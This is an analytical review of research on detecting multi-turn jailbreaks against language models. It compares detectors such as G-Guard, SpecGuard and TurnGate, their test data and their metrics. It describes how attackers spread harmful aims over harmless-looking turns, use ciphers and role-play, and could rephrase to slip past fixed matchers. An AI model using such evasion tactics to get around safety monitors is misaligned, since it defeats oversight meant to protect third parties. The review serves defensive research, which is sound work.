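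The same gain may not appear elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the attacks in this dataset use word-substitution ciphers and spread the instructions over several prompts, so a single prompt may be impossible to understand without the others. Each login question, however, is clear on its own. Second, Qiu and Li chose JDPI's threshold using prompts that contained the whole request. The accumulated history increasingly resembles such a prompt, while a single turn contains only part of the request, so some of the gain may come from giving JDPI input that suits its threshold.

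### Who wrote the test conversations?

The three test sets differ in who or what produced the conversations.

| Detector | Attacks | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 105 from automated attack tools, 70 from people testing models, 35 mixed | 200 each of general chat, function calling, instruction following and assistant dialogues |
| Hierarchical detector | 3,211 made for the project, 2,645 from published collections | 3,728 from users and volunteers, 2,937 synthetic dialogues from a collection called UltraChat, 1,246 made for the project, 271 other |
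| JDPI | 568 cipher attacks | 168 on harmless subjects, 160 with harmful vocabulary but harmless goals |

Language models or other automatic methods produced at least 69% of the attacks in the hierarchical detector's dataset. That figure includes 802 attacks from Red Queen, a published collection that Albrethsen and colleagues class as automated. UltraChat and the conversations made for the project account for 51% of the harmless class. Large parts of both classes are therefore synthetic, but the harmless class contains far more writing by ordinary users.

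*Conf-Guard* shows how researchers generate both malicious and harmless synthetic conversations. They gave the language model playing the attacker a topic and a technique, such as role-play, and required its last message to be a jailbreak attempt. For the harmless conversations, they told the model that it was looking for information and should ask "clear and concise questions". Most real users are less orderly. They paste in half-finished code, change the subject, write violent fiction and argue with the model.

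Generated harmless conversations can be much too easy to recognize as harmless. When GPT-4.1 was the monitor in the *Conf-Guard* tests, it stopped none of the generated conversations but about 13% of real harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of chats between users and ChatGPT.

Sheta and colleagues measured the same problem with the attacks held constant. They compared the 537 human-written attacks first with 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated on subjects such as cooking and travel, and then with their 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. With prompts in groups of three, AUC fell from 0.98 with the generated conversations to 0.76 with the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the generated conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

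Part of that gap comes from length. Sheta and colleagues scored each conversation by its highest-scoring group of prompts, so longer conversations had more chances of a high score. Most of the generated conversations had only two turns, whereas they matched the real ones to the attacks in length. Some of the real conversations also contained jailbreak templates, and flagging those may have been correct.

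### What a detector can learn instead of intent

In training, a detector can learn any feature that separates attacks from harmless conversations, even one unrelated to the user's aim. In DeepContext's test set, the attacks have a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, so a detector could improve its score somewhat just by counting turns. Each collection used in the test set also supplied only attacks or only harmless conversations, so a detector that recognised a collection's style or formatting could infer the label without understanding the conversation.

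Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that detectors of single malicious prompts pick up cues specific to their training datasets. The study used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and between 28% and 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets. An AUC of 0.912 is far above chance, so the classifiers had also learned something general, but less than the usual test on prompts from the same datasets suggested.

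JDPI did worse when Qiu and Li trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. It classified 95% of the test prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of single prompts, correctly when trained on that dataset. Its accuracy on the same prompts fell to 61% when it was trained on the cipher conversations instead. Labeling every prompt harmful would have been correct for 52% of them.

Vocabulary is another cue, as JDPI's false alarms show. With the conversation history, it flagged none of the 168 conversations on harmless subjects. All 72 of its false alarms came from the 160 conversations that combined harmful vocabulary with a harmless goal. For a monitor that reads the login session, the administrator belongs in this second group, because a security review uses much the same words as an attack.

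Hard negatives, harmless conversations chosen because they resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, can expose this weakness. The hierarchical detector's developers made 1,246 of them, including discussions of penetration testing and long conversations that become steadily more complex. They make up 15% of the harmless class, so the overall false-positive rate can be low even if the detector often flags them. The detector's rate was 2.8%, or about 230 conversations. If all of those were hard negatives, it would have flagged 18% of the hard negatives.

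### Why the F1 scores do not form a ranking

F1 is 0.84 for DeepContext, 0.94 for the hierarchical detector, and 0.92 for JDPI, calculated from its counts with history. These scores are not directly comparable because F1 depends on the share of attacks, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, and that share differs widely across the three test sets. The last row below recalculates F1 for traffic in which 2% of conversations are malicious, keeping each detector's recall and false-positive rate the same.

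| | DeepContext | Hierarchical detector | JDPI with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks in the test set | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| F1 in the test | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| F1 if 2% were malicious | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

JDPI drops from near the top to last place because of its false-positive rate of 22%.

The last row is not a fair ranking either, because recall depends on how well the attackers hid their aims, and the false-positive rate depends on how closely the harmless conversations resemble attacks. Almost half of the harmless conversations used to test JDPI contained harmful vocabulary, and DeepContext might have done no better on the same set. Ranking the detectors would require running all three on the same conversations, preferably with harmless ones from real users asking about the same subjects as the attackers.

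## Can the relations between turns be written down explicitly?

G-Guard and SpecGuard record the relations between turns in a form that people can inspect, whereas a running state like DeepContext's does not show an analyst which turns belong together or why the score rose. G-Guard connects a user's queries in a graph when they mention the same things. SpecGuard describes each turn with yes-or-no facts and checks their sequence against ten written rules. Both systems infer these relations from the text, so the relations can be wrong.

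### How G-Guard builds its graph

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multi-turn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with five questions about a data breach at Yahoo. The user asks what happened, which vulnerabilities the attackers exploited, what techniques are common, how these affect user accounts, and finally how attackers typically get into email accounts in such breaches. ChatGPT-4o refuses a direct request for help with hacking an email account, but it answers the last question in detail.

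G-Guard reads only the user's queries. It represents them as a graph, which consists of nodes and of edges that connect pairs of nodes. For each new query, it takes four steps:

1. A tool called GraphRAG extracts the entities that the query mentions, such as "password" or "help desk", and the relations between them. Each entity becomes a node and each relation an edge.
2. G-Guard adds a node for the query itself and connects it to its entities.
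3. It merges this small graph with the graph of the earlier queries. An entity that occurs in both becomes a single node, which then connects the old query to the new one.
4. A graph neural network, a network that calculates with nodes and their neighbours, classifies the latest query as harmful or harmless.

In the login session, P2 is about when the system locks an account, and P4 is about which accounts skip the second login step. They share a node only if the extractor gives the entity the same name, such as "account", both times. P3, about password resets, shares no entity with them, so it joins the rest of the graph only if the extractor also records that a password belongs to an account. In the Yahoo example, the last question mentions "such breaches" but not Yahoo, so an extractor that processes only that question may fail to connect it to the first one.

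### One round of message passing

Each node starts with an embedding of its text. The network then updates all nodes in rounds, and in each round a node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. G-Guard uses a standard design, the graph convolutional network, which in its basic form calculates

hᵢ′ = ReLU( Σⱼ hⱼW / √(dᵢdⱼ) )

The sum covers node i and its direct neighbours. The number dᵢ is one more than the number of edges at node i, W is a matrix learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

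Suppose for simplicity that every node holds a single number and that W is 1. P2 starts at 1 and all other nodes at 0. P2 has edges to "account" and "lockout", and P4 has edges to "account" and "second login step". P2, P4 and "account" each have two edges, so d is 3 for each. After one round, "account" holds 1/√(3 × 3), or 1/3, but P4 still holds 0 because it is not a direct neighbour of P2. In the second round, P4 receives a third of what "account" holds, which is 1/9.

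Two queries that share only an entity therefore need two rounds to affect each other, and little of the signal arrives. An entity with many edges passes even less to each neighbour, because its d is larger. "Account" would have many edges in almost any conversation about login systems.

### Attention and the labelled question

A separate attention layer computes a weighted sum of the query embeddings, which produces one vector for the whole conversation. G-Guard uses this vector to search a database of short, labeled questions and adds the most similar one to the graph as a node. The node's text begins with "It is harmful" or "It is benign", and its edge to the latest query has a weight equal to the similarity between the two.

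G-Guard also uses the attention weights to limit the size of the graph. When the graph exceeds a set number of nodes, G-Guard keeps mainly the entities from the queries with the highest weights. In an example from the paper, the second query's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the third query arrives, so G-Guard drops the entities that only the second query mentions. This pruning keeps the speed stable even beyond 500 queries. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may also remove important context when a user spreads a harmful aim over many turns, which is the case G-Guard is meant to detect.

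### How well G-Guard performed

For the tests, Huang and colleagues used ActorAttack, an automated attack method, to expand single questions into series of harmless-looking ones. The original questions came from two public collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and from ChatGPT-4o.

| Source of the questions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy without the labelled question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
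| HarmBench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Llama Guard's recall rounded to 0 on all three sets, and WildGuard's was at most 0.02. Both received only the user's prompts.

The perfect result on HarmBench is uninformative. Every detector's accuracy on that set equals its recall, which happens when all the test queries are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 1.00.

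JailbreakBench is a better test because about half of its queries are harmless. G-Guard's accuracy and recall there imply a false-positive rate of about 27%. Without the similar labelled question that G-Guard looks up, the rate was about 65% and the accuracy was little better than chance. So on this set, G-Guard's ability to tell harmful from harmless queries came mostly from this lookup and little from the graph of entities.

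The lookup may also have had an unfair advantage. The harmful questions in the database come from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, the same sources as the test questions. If the database contains the question that ActorAttack expanded, G-Guard can retrieve that question and its label. Huang and colleagues describe no step that prevents this. In real use, the database may contain nothing that matches the attacker's aim.

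### What an entity graph leaves out

Merging the queries produces the same nodes and edges regardless of the order in which they arrive. G-Guard treats the latest query separately, since that is the one it classifies, but the graph doesn't record the order of the earlier ones. A user who moves from general questions to specific ones can therefore produce the same graph as one who jumps back and forth, even though many multi-turn attacks escalate steadily.

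The structure also does not represent negation. "Which accounts skip the second login step?" and "How do I make sure that no account skips the second login step?" mention the same entities. The embeddings of the two queries differ somewhat, so the network may still separate them. The descriptions of the relations could also help, but Huang and colleagues do not explain how the network uses them. In a standard graph convolutional network, an edge carries only a weight.

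The graph also omits everything the model wrote. It is the same whether the model answered P4 or refused, and it lacks entities that first appear in a response. If R3 named the help desk's tool and P4 asked how "it" checks a caller's identity, the graph would miss this connection between the two turns because G-Guard does not process responses.

A designer could address these limits by adding nodes for responses and giving each edge a time and a type, but the graph would be larger and the extractor would have more to get wrong. Even then, people could inspect the graph but not the reason for the verdict. An analyst can see that P2 and P4 share an entity, but the judgement that P4 is harmful comes from trained weights, as in DeepContext.

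### SpecGuard: fifteen facts about each turn

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the criterion for an alarm explicit as well. It treats a conversation as a sequence of events and applies a method that engineers use to check whether robots and self-driving cars obey safety rules. For every turn, it determines which of fifteen facts hold.

| About | Facts |
|---|---|
| The history | the conversation concerns a harmful aim; an earlier turn established the aim that a later turn refers to |
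| The user's prompt | states or pursues a harmful aim; asks for steps or working details; uses a trick such as role-play or encoding; asks the model to continue; makes the request more specific or practical; refers to an earlier aim |
| The model's response | has substantive content; gives procedural detail; names a specific method; enables action, for instance with a workaround; gives harmful content about a particular target; helps partially; refuses effectively |

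Any number of facts can hold in one turn, including none. SpecGuard determines the facts about a prompt before it reads the response, and later messages cannot change the facts of an earlier turn. Unlike an entity graph, this record preserves the order of the turns and who wrote what.

The facts come from 52 text matchers, which are fixed tests built from dictionaries, search patterns and layout features such as numbered lists. The matchers have Chinese and English versions. One, for example, looks for requests for an exact quantity, and another looks for phrases that tell the model to ignore its instructions. Six further matchers connect a request to an aim from an earlier turn.

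SpecGuard needs more than a single match to establish a fact. It first combines the matches into a description of the request, including its subject, whether it is negated and whether it refers back to an earlier turn. It then checks conditions before recording the fact. For example, to record that a response gives detailed harmful help, it requires words from a harmful subject area, signs of a procedure, and a parameter or piece of code, all within at most three neighbouring sentences or list items. The request must also be practical, and the response must not be a refusal.

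### "Eventually" and "next"

The ten rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. SpecGuard uses only two of its temporal operators. F p, read "eventually p", is true at a turn if p holds in that turn or a later one. X p, read "next p", is true if there is a next turn and p holds in it. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

One rule describes a harmful aim that the user continues in the next turn:

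F( harmful aim ∧ X( request to continue ∧ detailed help ) )

"Detailed help" is an abbreviation for a combination of facts about the response:

substantive content ∧ (procedure ∨ method ∨ enabled action ∨ targeted content) ∧ ¬refusal

A conversation satisfies the rule if the user states a harmful aim in one turn and in the next turn asks the model to continue, and the model replies with detailed help.

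Four of the ten rules concern a single turn. For example, the user states a harmful aim and asks for steps, and the model supplies a procedure. The other six concern two adjacent turns. One matches a refusal followed by a renewed request and detailed help, and another matches partial help followed by a more ambitious request that succeeds. All ten require substantive help from the model, so a user cannot set off an alarm just by asking.

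### From a rule to an automaton

SpecGuard translates each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and may change state after each turn. A rule about a single turn needs two states, "searching" and "alarm". The automaton moves to "alarm" at the first turn that meets the rule's condition.

A rule about adjacent turns needs a third state, "pending". For the rule about a continued aim, the automaton works as follows:

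| State | Facts of the turn it reads | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | harmful aim | Pending |
| Searching | no harmful aim | Searching |
| Pending | request to continue and detailed help | Alarm |
| Pending | no such combination, but again a harmful aim | Pending |
| Pending | neither | Searching |
| Alarm | anything | Alarm |

The automaton never leaves "alarm", because later turns cannot undo a pattern that is already complete. It needs to store only its current state and a record of the pending turn's evidence, so the work per turn does not grow with the length of the conversation.

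In the login session, the facts might look like this, if the matchers interpret the text as a person would:

| Turn | Facts about the prompt | Facts about the response | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | substantive content | Searching |
| 2 | none | substantive content | Searching |
| 3 | asks for steps | substantive content, procedural detail | Searching |
| 4 | none | substantive content | Searching |
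| 5 | none | substantive content | Searching |

The third response meets the definition of detailed help, but the automaton never reaches "pending" because no prompt states a harmful aim. Seven of the other rules also require a harmful aim or subject in the prompt or the history. The remaining two begin with a refusal or partial help, and the model gave neither. SpecGuard therefore raises no alarm, which is correct if the user is an administrator but a miss if they are an intruder.

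Suppose instead that the user had written in the third turn, "I want to get into a colleague's account without her noticing. How does the help desk reset a password?" The automaton would move to "pending". If the user then wrote "go on" and the model explained how to persuade the help desk, it would move to "alarm". An unrelated question in between would return it to "searching", and this rule would miss the attack. Another rule might still catch it, because the history facts can carry an earlier aim forward, but only if SpecGuard's matchers recognised that aim when it first appeared.

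The limit of two adjacent turns is a choice by Li and colleagues and not a property of the logic. They chose it so that SpecGuard would not connect an old aim with help that the model gives much later on an unrelated matter. Nested operators can describe longer patterns. With suitable new facts, the formula

F( asks about ways in ∧ F( asks about exceptions ∧ F( asks about traces ) ) )

would cover the login session, however many other questions came between the three. It would also flag every administrator who asks about these subjects in that order. Writing the relation down makes it easy to check, but someone still has to find a relation that occurs mostly in attacks.

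### Replaying an alarm

When a rule is satisfied, SpecGuard produces a record of why, called a witness. The witness lists the rule, the turns that satisfied it, the facts that held in those turns and the passages of text that support each fact. It also includes two short codes, one calculated from the rule and one from the sequence of facts, which show whether either has changed since. A checking program repeats the match and rejects any witness it cannot reproduce.

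For the altered login session, the witness would list the sentence about the colleague's account, the words "go on", and the steps in the final response. If an auditor found that the sentence was dialogue for a crime novel, they could dismiss the alarm and tell the developers which matcher to correct.

During a conversation, SpecGuard holds back each response until the automata have processed it, and releases it only if none reaches "alarm". It can also run the same automata on a log afterwards. It processed 17,913 turns in 247 seconds, or about 14 milliseconds per turn, using four parallel processes on an Apple M4 processor without a graphics processor.

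Li and colleagues prove that each automaton raises an alarm exactly when its rule is satisfied. They also generated 5,000 random sequences of facts, 995 of which set off an alarm. These alarms produced 1,652 witnesses, since one sequence can satisfy several rules, and the checking program reproduced all of them. Li and colleagues point out that the proof and the test both take the facts as given, so neither shows that the facts are true of the conversation. The results on real test conversations also depend on the matchers, but Li and colleagues do not report how often each of the fifteen facts is right.

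This gap matters because the facts already contain much of the judgement. Li and colleagues exclude eleven observations that would amount to a verdict, among them "unsafe response" and "conversation intent". But they still accept the model's delivery of "harmful action details" as evidence of procedural detail. A conversation's subject alone, such as terrorism or privacy, can count as evidence that it concerns a harmful aim. The logic that combines the facts is exact, but what counts as harmful still depends on word lists and search patterns.

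### SpecGuard's results

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations in three sets. Two are the Chinese and English halves of SafeDialBench (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a collection of attacks that use seven strategies. Human annotators wrote the user's side of these conversations turn by turn, and chat models supplied the responses. The third set, SafeMTData, contains attacks generated with ActorAttack. The table gives F1, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

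| Monitor | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 0.981 (2.8%) | 0.942 (10.7%) | 0.939 (3.6%) |
| GuardReasoner | 0.759 (3.0%) | 0.638 (1.8%) | 0.717 (6.5%) |
| WildGuard | 0.449 (1.2%) | 0.652 (0.9%) | 0.694 (2.2%) |
| BingoGuard | 0.363 (1.2%) | 0.271 (1.8%) | 0.101 (7.6%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.160 (0.7%) | 0.173 (0.2%) | 0.235 (1.7%) |

On SafeDialBench, SpecGuard has an F1 of 0.962 and a false-positive rate of 6.7%, averaged over English and Chinese. However, it flagged harmless English conversations almost four times as often as Chinese ones. At the English rates, if 2% of conversations were malicious, about five out of six alarms would be false.

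SpecGuard's recall was 98.4% on the Chinese set, 96.9% on the English set and 90.7% on SafeMTData. The other four monitors are guard models that judged each turn without the history and flagged a conversation if any turn looked unsafe. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of SpecGuard's rules from the effect of seeing more of the conversation.

A second experiment separates these effects better. Li and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed only which rules were active.

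| Active rules | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules about one turn | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Six rules about adjacent turns | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| All ten | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.939 |

The four rules about a single turn alone had a much higher F1 than any of the guard models, so most of SpecGuard's lead comes from its facts and from combining them within a turn, although one of the four rules uses a fact about the history. With the rules about adjacent turns added, SpecGuard caught 25 more attacks on the Chinese set, 172 on the English set and 184 on SafeMTData, with only 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. This is good evidence that relations between turns help detect attacks. The benefit is largest on SafeMTData, whose attacks consist of harmless-looking questions.

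SpecGuard can flag a conversation only if its matchers find a harmful aim, a harmful subject, a refusal or partial help somewhere in it. Its recall on SafeMTData therefore implies that at least 90.7% of the attacks in that dataset contain wording that fixed patterns can recognise. The login session contains no such wording, so SpecGuard's results on SafeMTData may not carry over to attackers who phrase their questions as carefully.

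### Where the test conversations came from

SpecGuard has no trained weights, but Li and colleagues used existing conversations to write and check its matchers. They took these from WildChat, WildGuardMix (published with WildGuard) and the training part of MTID, the collection that Shen and colleagues built for their own monitor. None of the three is a test set, and Li and colleagues state that they fixed the facts, matchers and rules before the evaluation, so there is no sign that they wrote matchers for particular test conversations.

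A looser connection is that several matchers correspond to attack strategies in SafeDialBench. One strategy asks the model to play a role, and a matcher looks for invented personas. Another asks for the opposite of what the attacker wants and then has the model reverse it, and two matchers look for reversals. A third replaces the harmful subject with words like "it", and SpecGuard has matchers for references to earlier aims. These tactics are well known, so the developers could have taken them from the wider literature. Either way, the test provides little evidence about tactics that nobody had described when the developers wrote the matchers.

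Li and colleagues do not name a source for the harmless conversations. Cao and colleagues published 2,016 Chinese and 2,037 English conversations, all designed as attacks. Li and colleagues count 1,981 positive conversations in Chinese and 2,005 in English, about 98% of the original numbers, plus 1,621 and 1,634 negative ones. Nearly all the original attacks therefore seem to have become positives, and the harmless conversations seem to have come from somewhere else.

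The meaning of the positive labels is also unclear. Li and colleagues define a positive SafeDialBench conversation as one in which the model's response violates safety rules, and say they kept the collection's own labels. But Cao and colleagues have model judges score each response from 1 to 10, and their annotators could end a conversation when the model firmly refused. If some positives are failed attacks, the results measure the detection of attacks more than of harmful responses.

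Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, also lacked harmless conversations when they tested a monitor that tracks a model's internal state from turn to turn. They had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the topic of each attack, and replaced it if any of three classifiers flagged one of its turns. Matching the topics keeps a detector from relying on them, but the filtering removes the harmless conversations most likely to cause false alarms. If the harmless conversations in SpecGuard's test came from a similar process, its false-positive rate could be much higher with real users, as GradSafe's was.

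Li and colleagues also list SafeDream's published results next to their own, but only as context. On SafeDialBench, SafeDream has an F1 of 0.901 and SpecGuard 0.962, with almost the same false-positive rate. The gap of 0.06 may come from differences between the tests. Both studies also tested WildGuard on SafeDialBench, and Yan and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 17.7%, while Li and colleagues reported only about 1%.

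Li and colleagues used some of the real conversations in WildChat while developing SpecGuard. Running the finished rules on WildChat conversations they had not used would show how often SpecGuard flags ordinary users, which could settle part of this question, but they report no such figure.

### Fixed matchers and attackers who rephrase

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who adapts to the model's responses, but their test conversations were all written in advance, so nobody was trying to get around SpecGuard. A dictionary may contain "hack into an account" but not "get back into a mailbox whose owner has left", and if the matchers miss the aim, the rules that depend on it cannot work. An attacker with a copy of the matchers could try different phrasings until no matcher set off an alarm. Li and colleagues concede that the published rules could help attackers, but argue that they mainly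 help defenders, who can revise them as attacks change.

SpecGuard is easier to revise than a trained detector. When it misses an attack, its developers can look up which fact was absent, add a phrase and rerun all earlier conversations to see what else the phrase flags. However, each correction covers only the wording that someone thought of, and every added phrase may also occur in harmless conversations. A language model could replace the matchers and would probably recognise many more paraphrases. The witness would still show which facts satisfied the rule, but an auditor could no longer trace each fact to a fixed pattern and would have to judge whether the model had identified the fact correctly.

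## Why does it matter what the model answered?

Suppose two users send the five login questions in the same words. The first user's model answers from general knowledge. The second user's model can search the company's documents, and it names the login system, the questions the help desk asks callers, and the accounts that skip the second login step. A monitor that reads only prompts has to give both sessions the same score, although only the second user has learned much that would help with a break-in.

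All of Li and colleagues' rules for SpecGuard require substantive help in the model's answers, but SpecGuard detects that help by matching fixed patterns. Shen and colleagues trained their monitor, TurnGate, on examples to detect when the answers become enough to cause harm.

### One request, several possible answers

Even a single request can have both safe and harmful answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the more neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the other, because OpenAI had trained it to comply or refuse according to the intent a prompt seemed to express.

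For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on the safety of the answer instead. The model's reward for a response is

r = h · s,

where h measures how helpful the response is and s how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation makes s zero, so no amount of helpfulness can earn a reward. A general answer can still earn one where a detailed answer would be dangerous. Under the revised policy, for example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not instructions.

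Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. Judging the answer instead of the apparent intent therefore made the model more useful without making it less safe. Under the new policy, the model should still refuse when a user openly states a harmful aim.

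The reward applies to one response at a time, so it does not cover answers that are harmful only in combination.

### The harmful closure turn

At each turn t, TurnGate receives

xₜ = (hₜ₋₁, qₜ, r̃ₜ).

Here hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, qₜ is the user's new prompt, and r̃ₜ is the candidate response, which the model has written but the user has not yet received. The function Suff(xₜ, g) is Shen and colleagues' test for harmful capability, which equals 1 if all this information is enough for the aim g. The harmful closure turn is the first turn at which that happens:

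t* = min{ t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 }

If it never happens, t* is infinite.

For the second login user and the aim "break into this company", t* might be 4, because the fourth response would name the exempt accounts. A monitor that withholds this response keeps the user from getting the last piece they need. For the first user, t* is infinite if the general answers never become sufficient for that aim.

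The exact turn depends on what the user already knows. An intruder who has learned about the help desk elsewhere needs fewer answers than one who starts from nothing. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their closure turns estimates.

Pramod and colleagues mark a "harm window" in each harmful record of an AI agent's work and give a monitor credit if its first flag falls anywhere inside it. This is less strict than giving full credit only for the exact turn. In one record, the window opens at message 25, where the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes at message 68, where a tool call completes the harm. A first flag at message 14 is early, and one at message 71 is late. This window is unusually wide, but the median for such records is 10 messages.

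### Blocking as a stopping problem

At every turn, TurnGate either passes the response or blocks it and ends the dialogue. If it waits, it gets more evidence about where the conversation is heading, but it cannot take back a response it has already passed. Mathematicians call this a stopping problem because the task is to choose when to stop rather than to classify a finished conversation.

Shen and colleagues assign a separate value to each possible outcome.

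| Dialogue | What the monitor does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | passes every turn | u_ben |
| Harmless | blocks at any turn | −c_fp |
| Harmful | blocks at t* | u_hit |
| Harmful | blocks before t* | −c_early · (1 − φ) |
| Harmful | passes the response at t* | −c_miss |

φ gives partial credit for blocks that come close to the closure turn. In the main version, it is the turn of the block divided by t*. *TurnGate*, the project's web page (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a dialogue with t* = 4. A block at turn 2 has φ = 0.5, so it receives half the full penalty for an early block.

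The penalties are separate because the errors affect different people. A missed attack can harm a third party, whereas a false alarm interrupts a harmless user. An early block in a harmful dialogue frustrates only the attacker, but it is still penalised because the dialogue did not yet contain enough to cause harm, and a harmless user could have reached the same point. This discourages blocking whole subjects as soon as they come up. A provider that cared only about stopping attackers could set c_early to zero and still penalise false alarms through c_fp.

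### The MTID dialogues

To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID), which contains 8,000 harmful dialogues and 8,000 hard negatives. All derive from 800 single prompts in WildJailbreak, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts on each of two subjects, chemistry and cybersecurity. A program played the user and turned each prompt into 20 different conversations with GPT-5.2.

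After each turn of the harmful dialogues, a language model judged whether the conversation so far was sufficient to achieve the original aim. t* is the first turn at which it was sufficient, and the dialogue ended there. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the label, and Shen and colleagues verified that the dialogue had been insufficient one turn earlier.

The harmless dialogues did not go through the same test. Their t* is infinite because they started from a harmless aim, rather than because a judge ruled out a harmful use of their content. In one example, the original aim is to define the term "drug trafficking", but the third question is about blind spots in border enforcement. The answer to that question might have counted towards a harmful aim if the dialogue had started from one. The labels therefore depend partly on the purpose that the researchers assigned and partly on what the answers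 enable.

Shen and colleagues split the original prompts into training, validation and test sets before generating the dialogues, so no aim appears in more than one set. The test set has 15% of the prompts (60 harmful and 60 harmless), each with 20 dialogues. Dialogues from the same prompt are not independent, so the results are less certain than they would be with 2,400 separate conversations.

### Training in two stages

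TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters. It outputs a single digit, 0 for "block" or 1 for "pass".

In the first stage, supervised training, Shen and colleagues split each dialogue into one example per turn. The correct answer is "block" at t* and "pass" at every other turn, so a model can do well on most examples by hardly ever blocking. To counter this, the researchers weight each example by how much reward or penalty depends on that turn.

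The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model adjusts its decisions to increase a reward. Each turn has its own reward Rₜ, based on the values in the table above. The training signal for a decision also includes what happens later in the dialogue:

Aₜ = Rₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

The factor γλ reduces the weight of later turns. Suppose a correct pass has a reward of 0.1, a miss has a reward of −1, and γλ is 0.9. If the monitor passes all three turns of a dialogue whose closure turn is 3, then A₃ = −1, A₂ = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and A₁ = 0.1 − 0.72 = −0.62. The first two passes were correct, but they still get a negative signal because the dialogue ended in a miss. The actual training also normalises the rewards and keeps the model close to its first-stage version.

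### How well TurnGate performed

The next table uses a nonstandard F1, the harmonic mean of the share of harmless dialogues that a monitor lets through and its average credit on harmful dialogues. An exact block earns a credit of 1, an early block φ and a miss 0. A monitor that blocks every dialogue immediately scores 0, as does one that blocks none.

| Monitor | Harmless let through | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at t* | F1 |
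|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 0.699 |
| TurnGate after the first stage | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 0.610 |
| Same model, one label per dialogue | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 0.568 |
| Same model, turn labels without weights | 93.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% | 0.361 |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 0.269 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.005 |

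TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful dialogues in time, but half of those blocks came early. Its F1 implies that the average early block had a φ of about 0.46, a little less than halfway to the closure turn. TurnGate is thus much better at predicting which dialogues will become harmful than at predicting when.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gain from reinforcement learning to more accurate timing, but the table only partly supports this. The second stage reduced misses by 20.2 percentage points, of which 7.1 became exact blocks and 13.1 became early ones. Early blocks probably increased because the training signal penalises earlier passes in a dialogue that ends in a miss, as in the example above.

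They also conclude that labels for individual turns work better than one label per dialogue. However, the turn labels helped only with the weights. Without them, the model trained on turn labels had a lower F1 than the model trained on whole-dialogue labels.

TurnGate blocked 16.6% of harmless dialogues, a rate that would be a serious problem in ordinary traffic. If 20 of 1,000 dialogues were harmful, TurnGate would stop 16 or 17 of them and interrupt about 163 harmless ones. It would probably interrupt fewer in practice, because most people do not discuss subjects that resemble those in MTID. But the rate is a fair estimate for users who do, such as the administrator asking about logins.

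### New subjects and repeated attempts

MTID covers only two subjects, so Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on one and tested it on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Missed | Harmless blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% | 0.745 |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% | 0.543 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% | 0.578 |

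They call the loss moderate, and TurnGate still had a higher F1 than the untrained monitors they compared it with. But the miss rate more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other. In chemistry, the share of harmless dialogues it blocked rose tenfold. Much of what TurnGate learned therefore seems specific to the subject.

The version trained on both subjects also had a lower F1 (0.699) than either specialist had on its own subject. Adding subjects to the training data may therefore make a monitor less accurate on each of them. If so, a provider that has to cover fraud, weapons and many other subjects might do better with several monitors.

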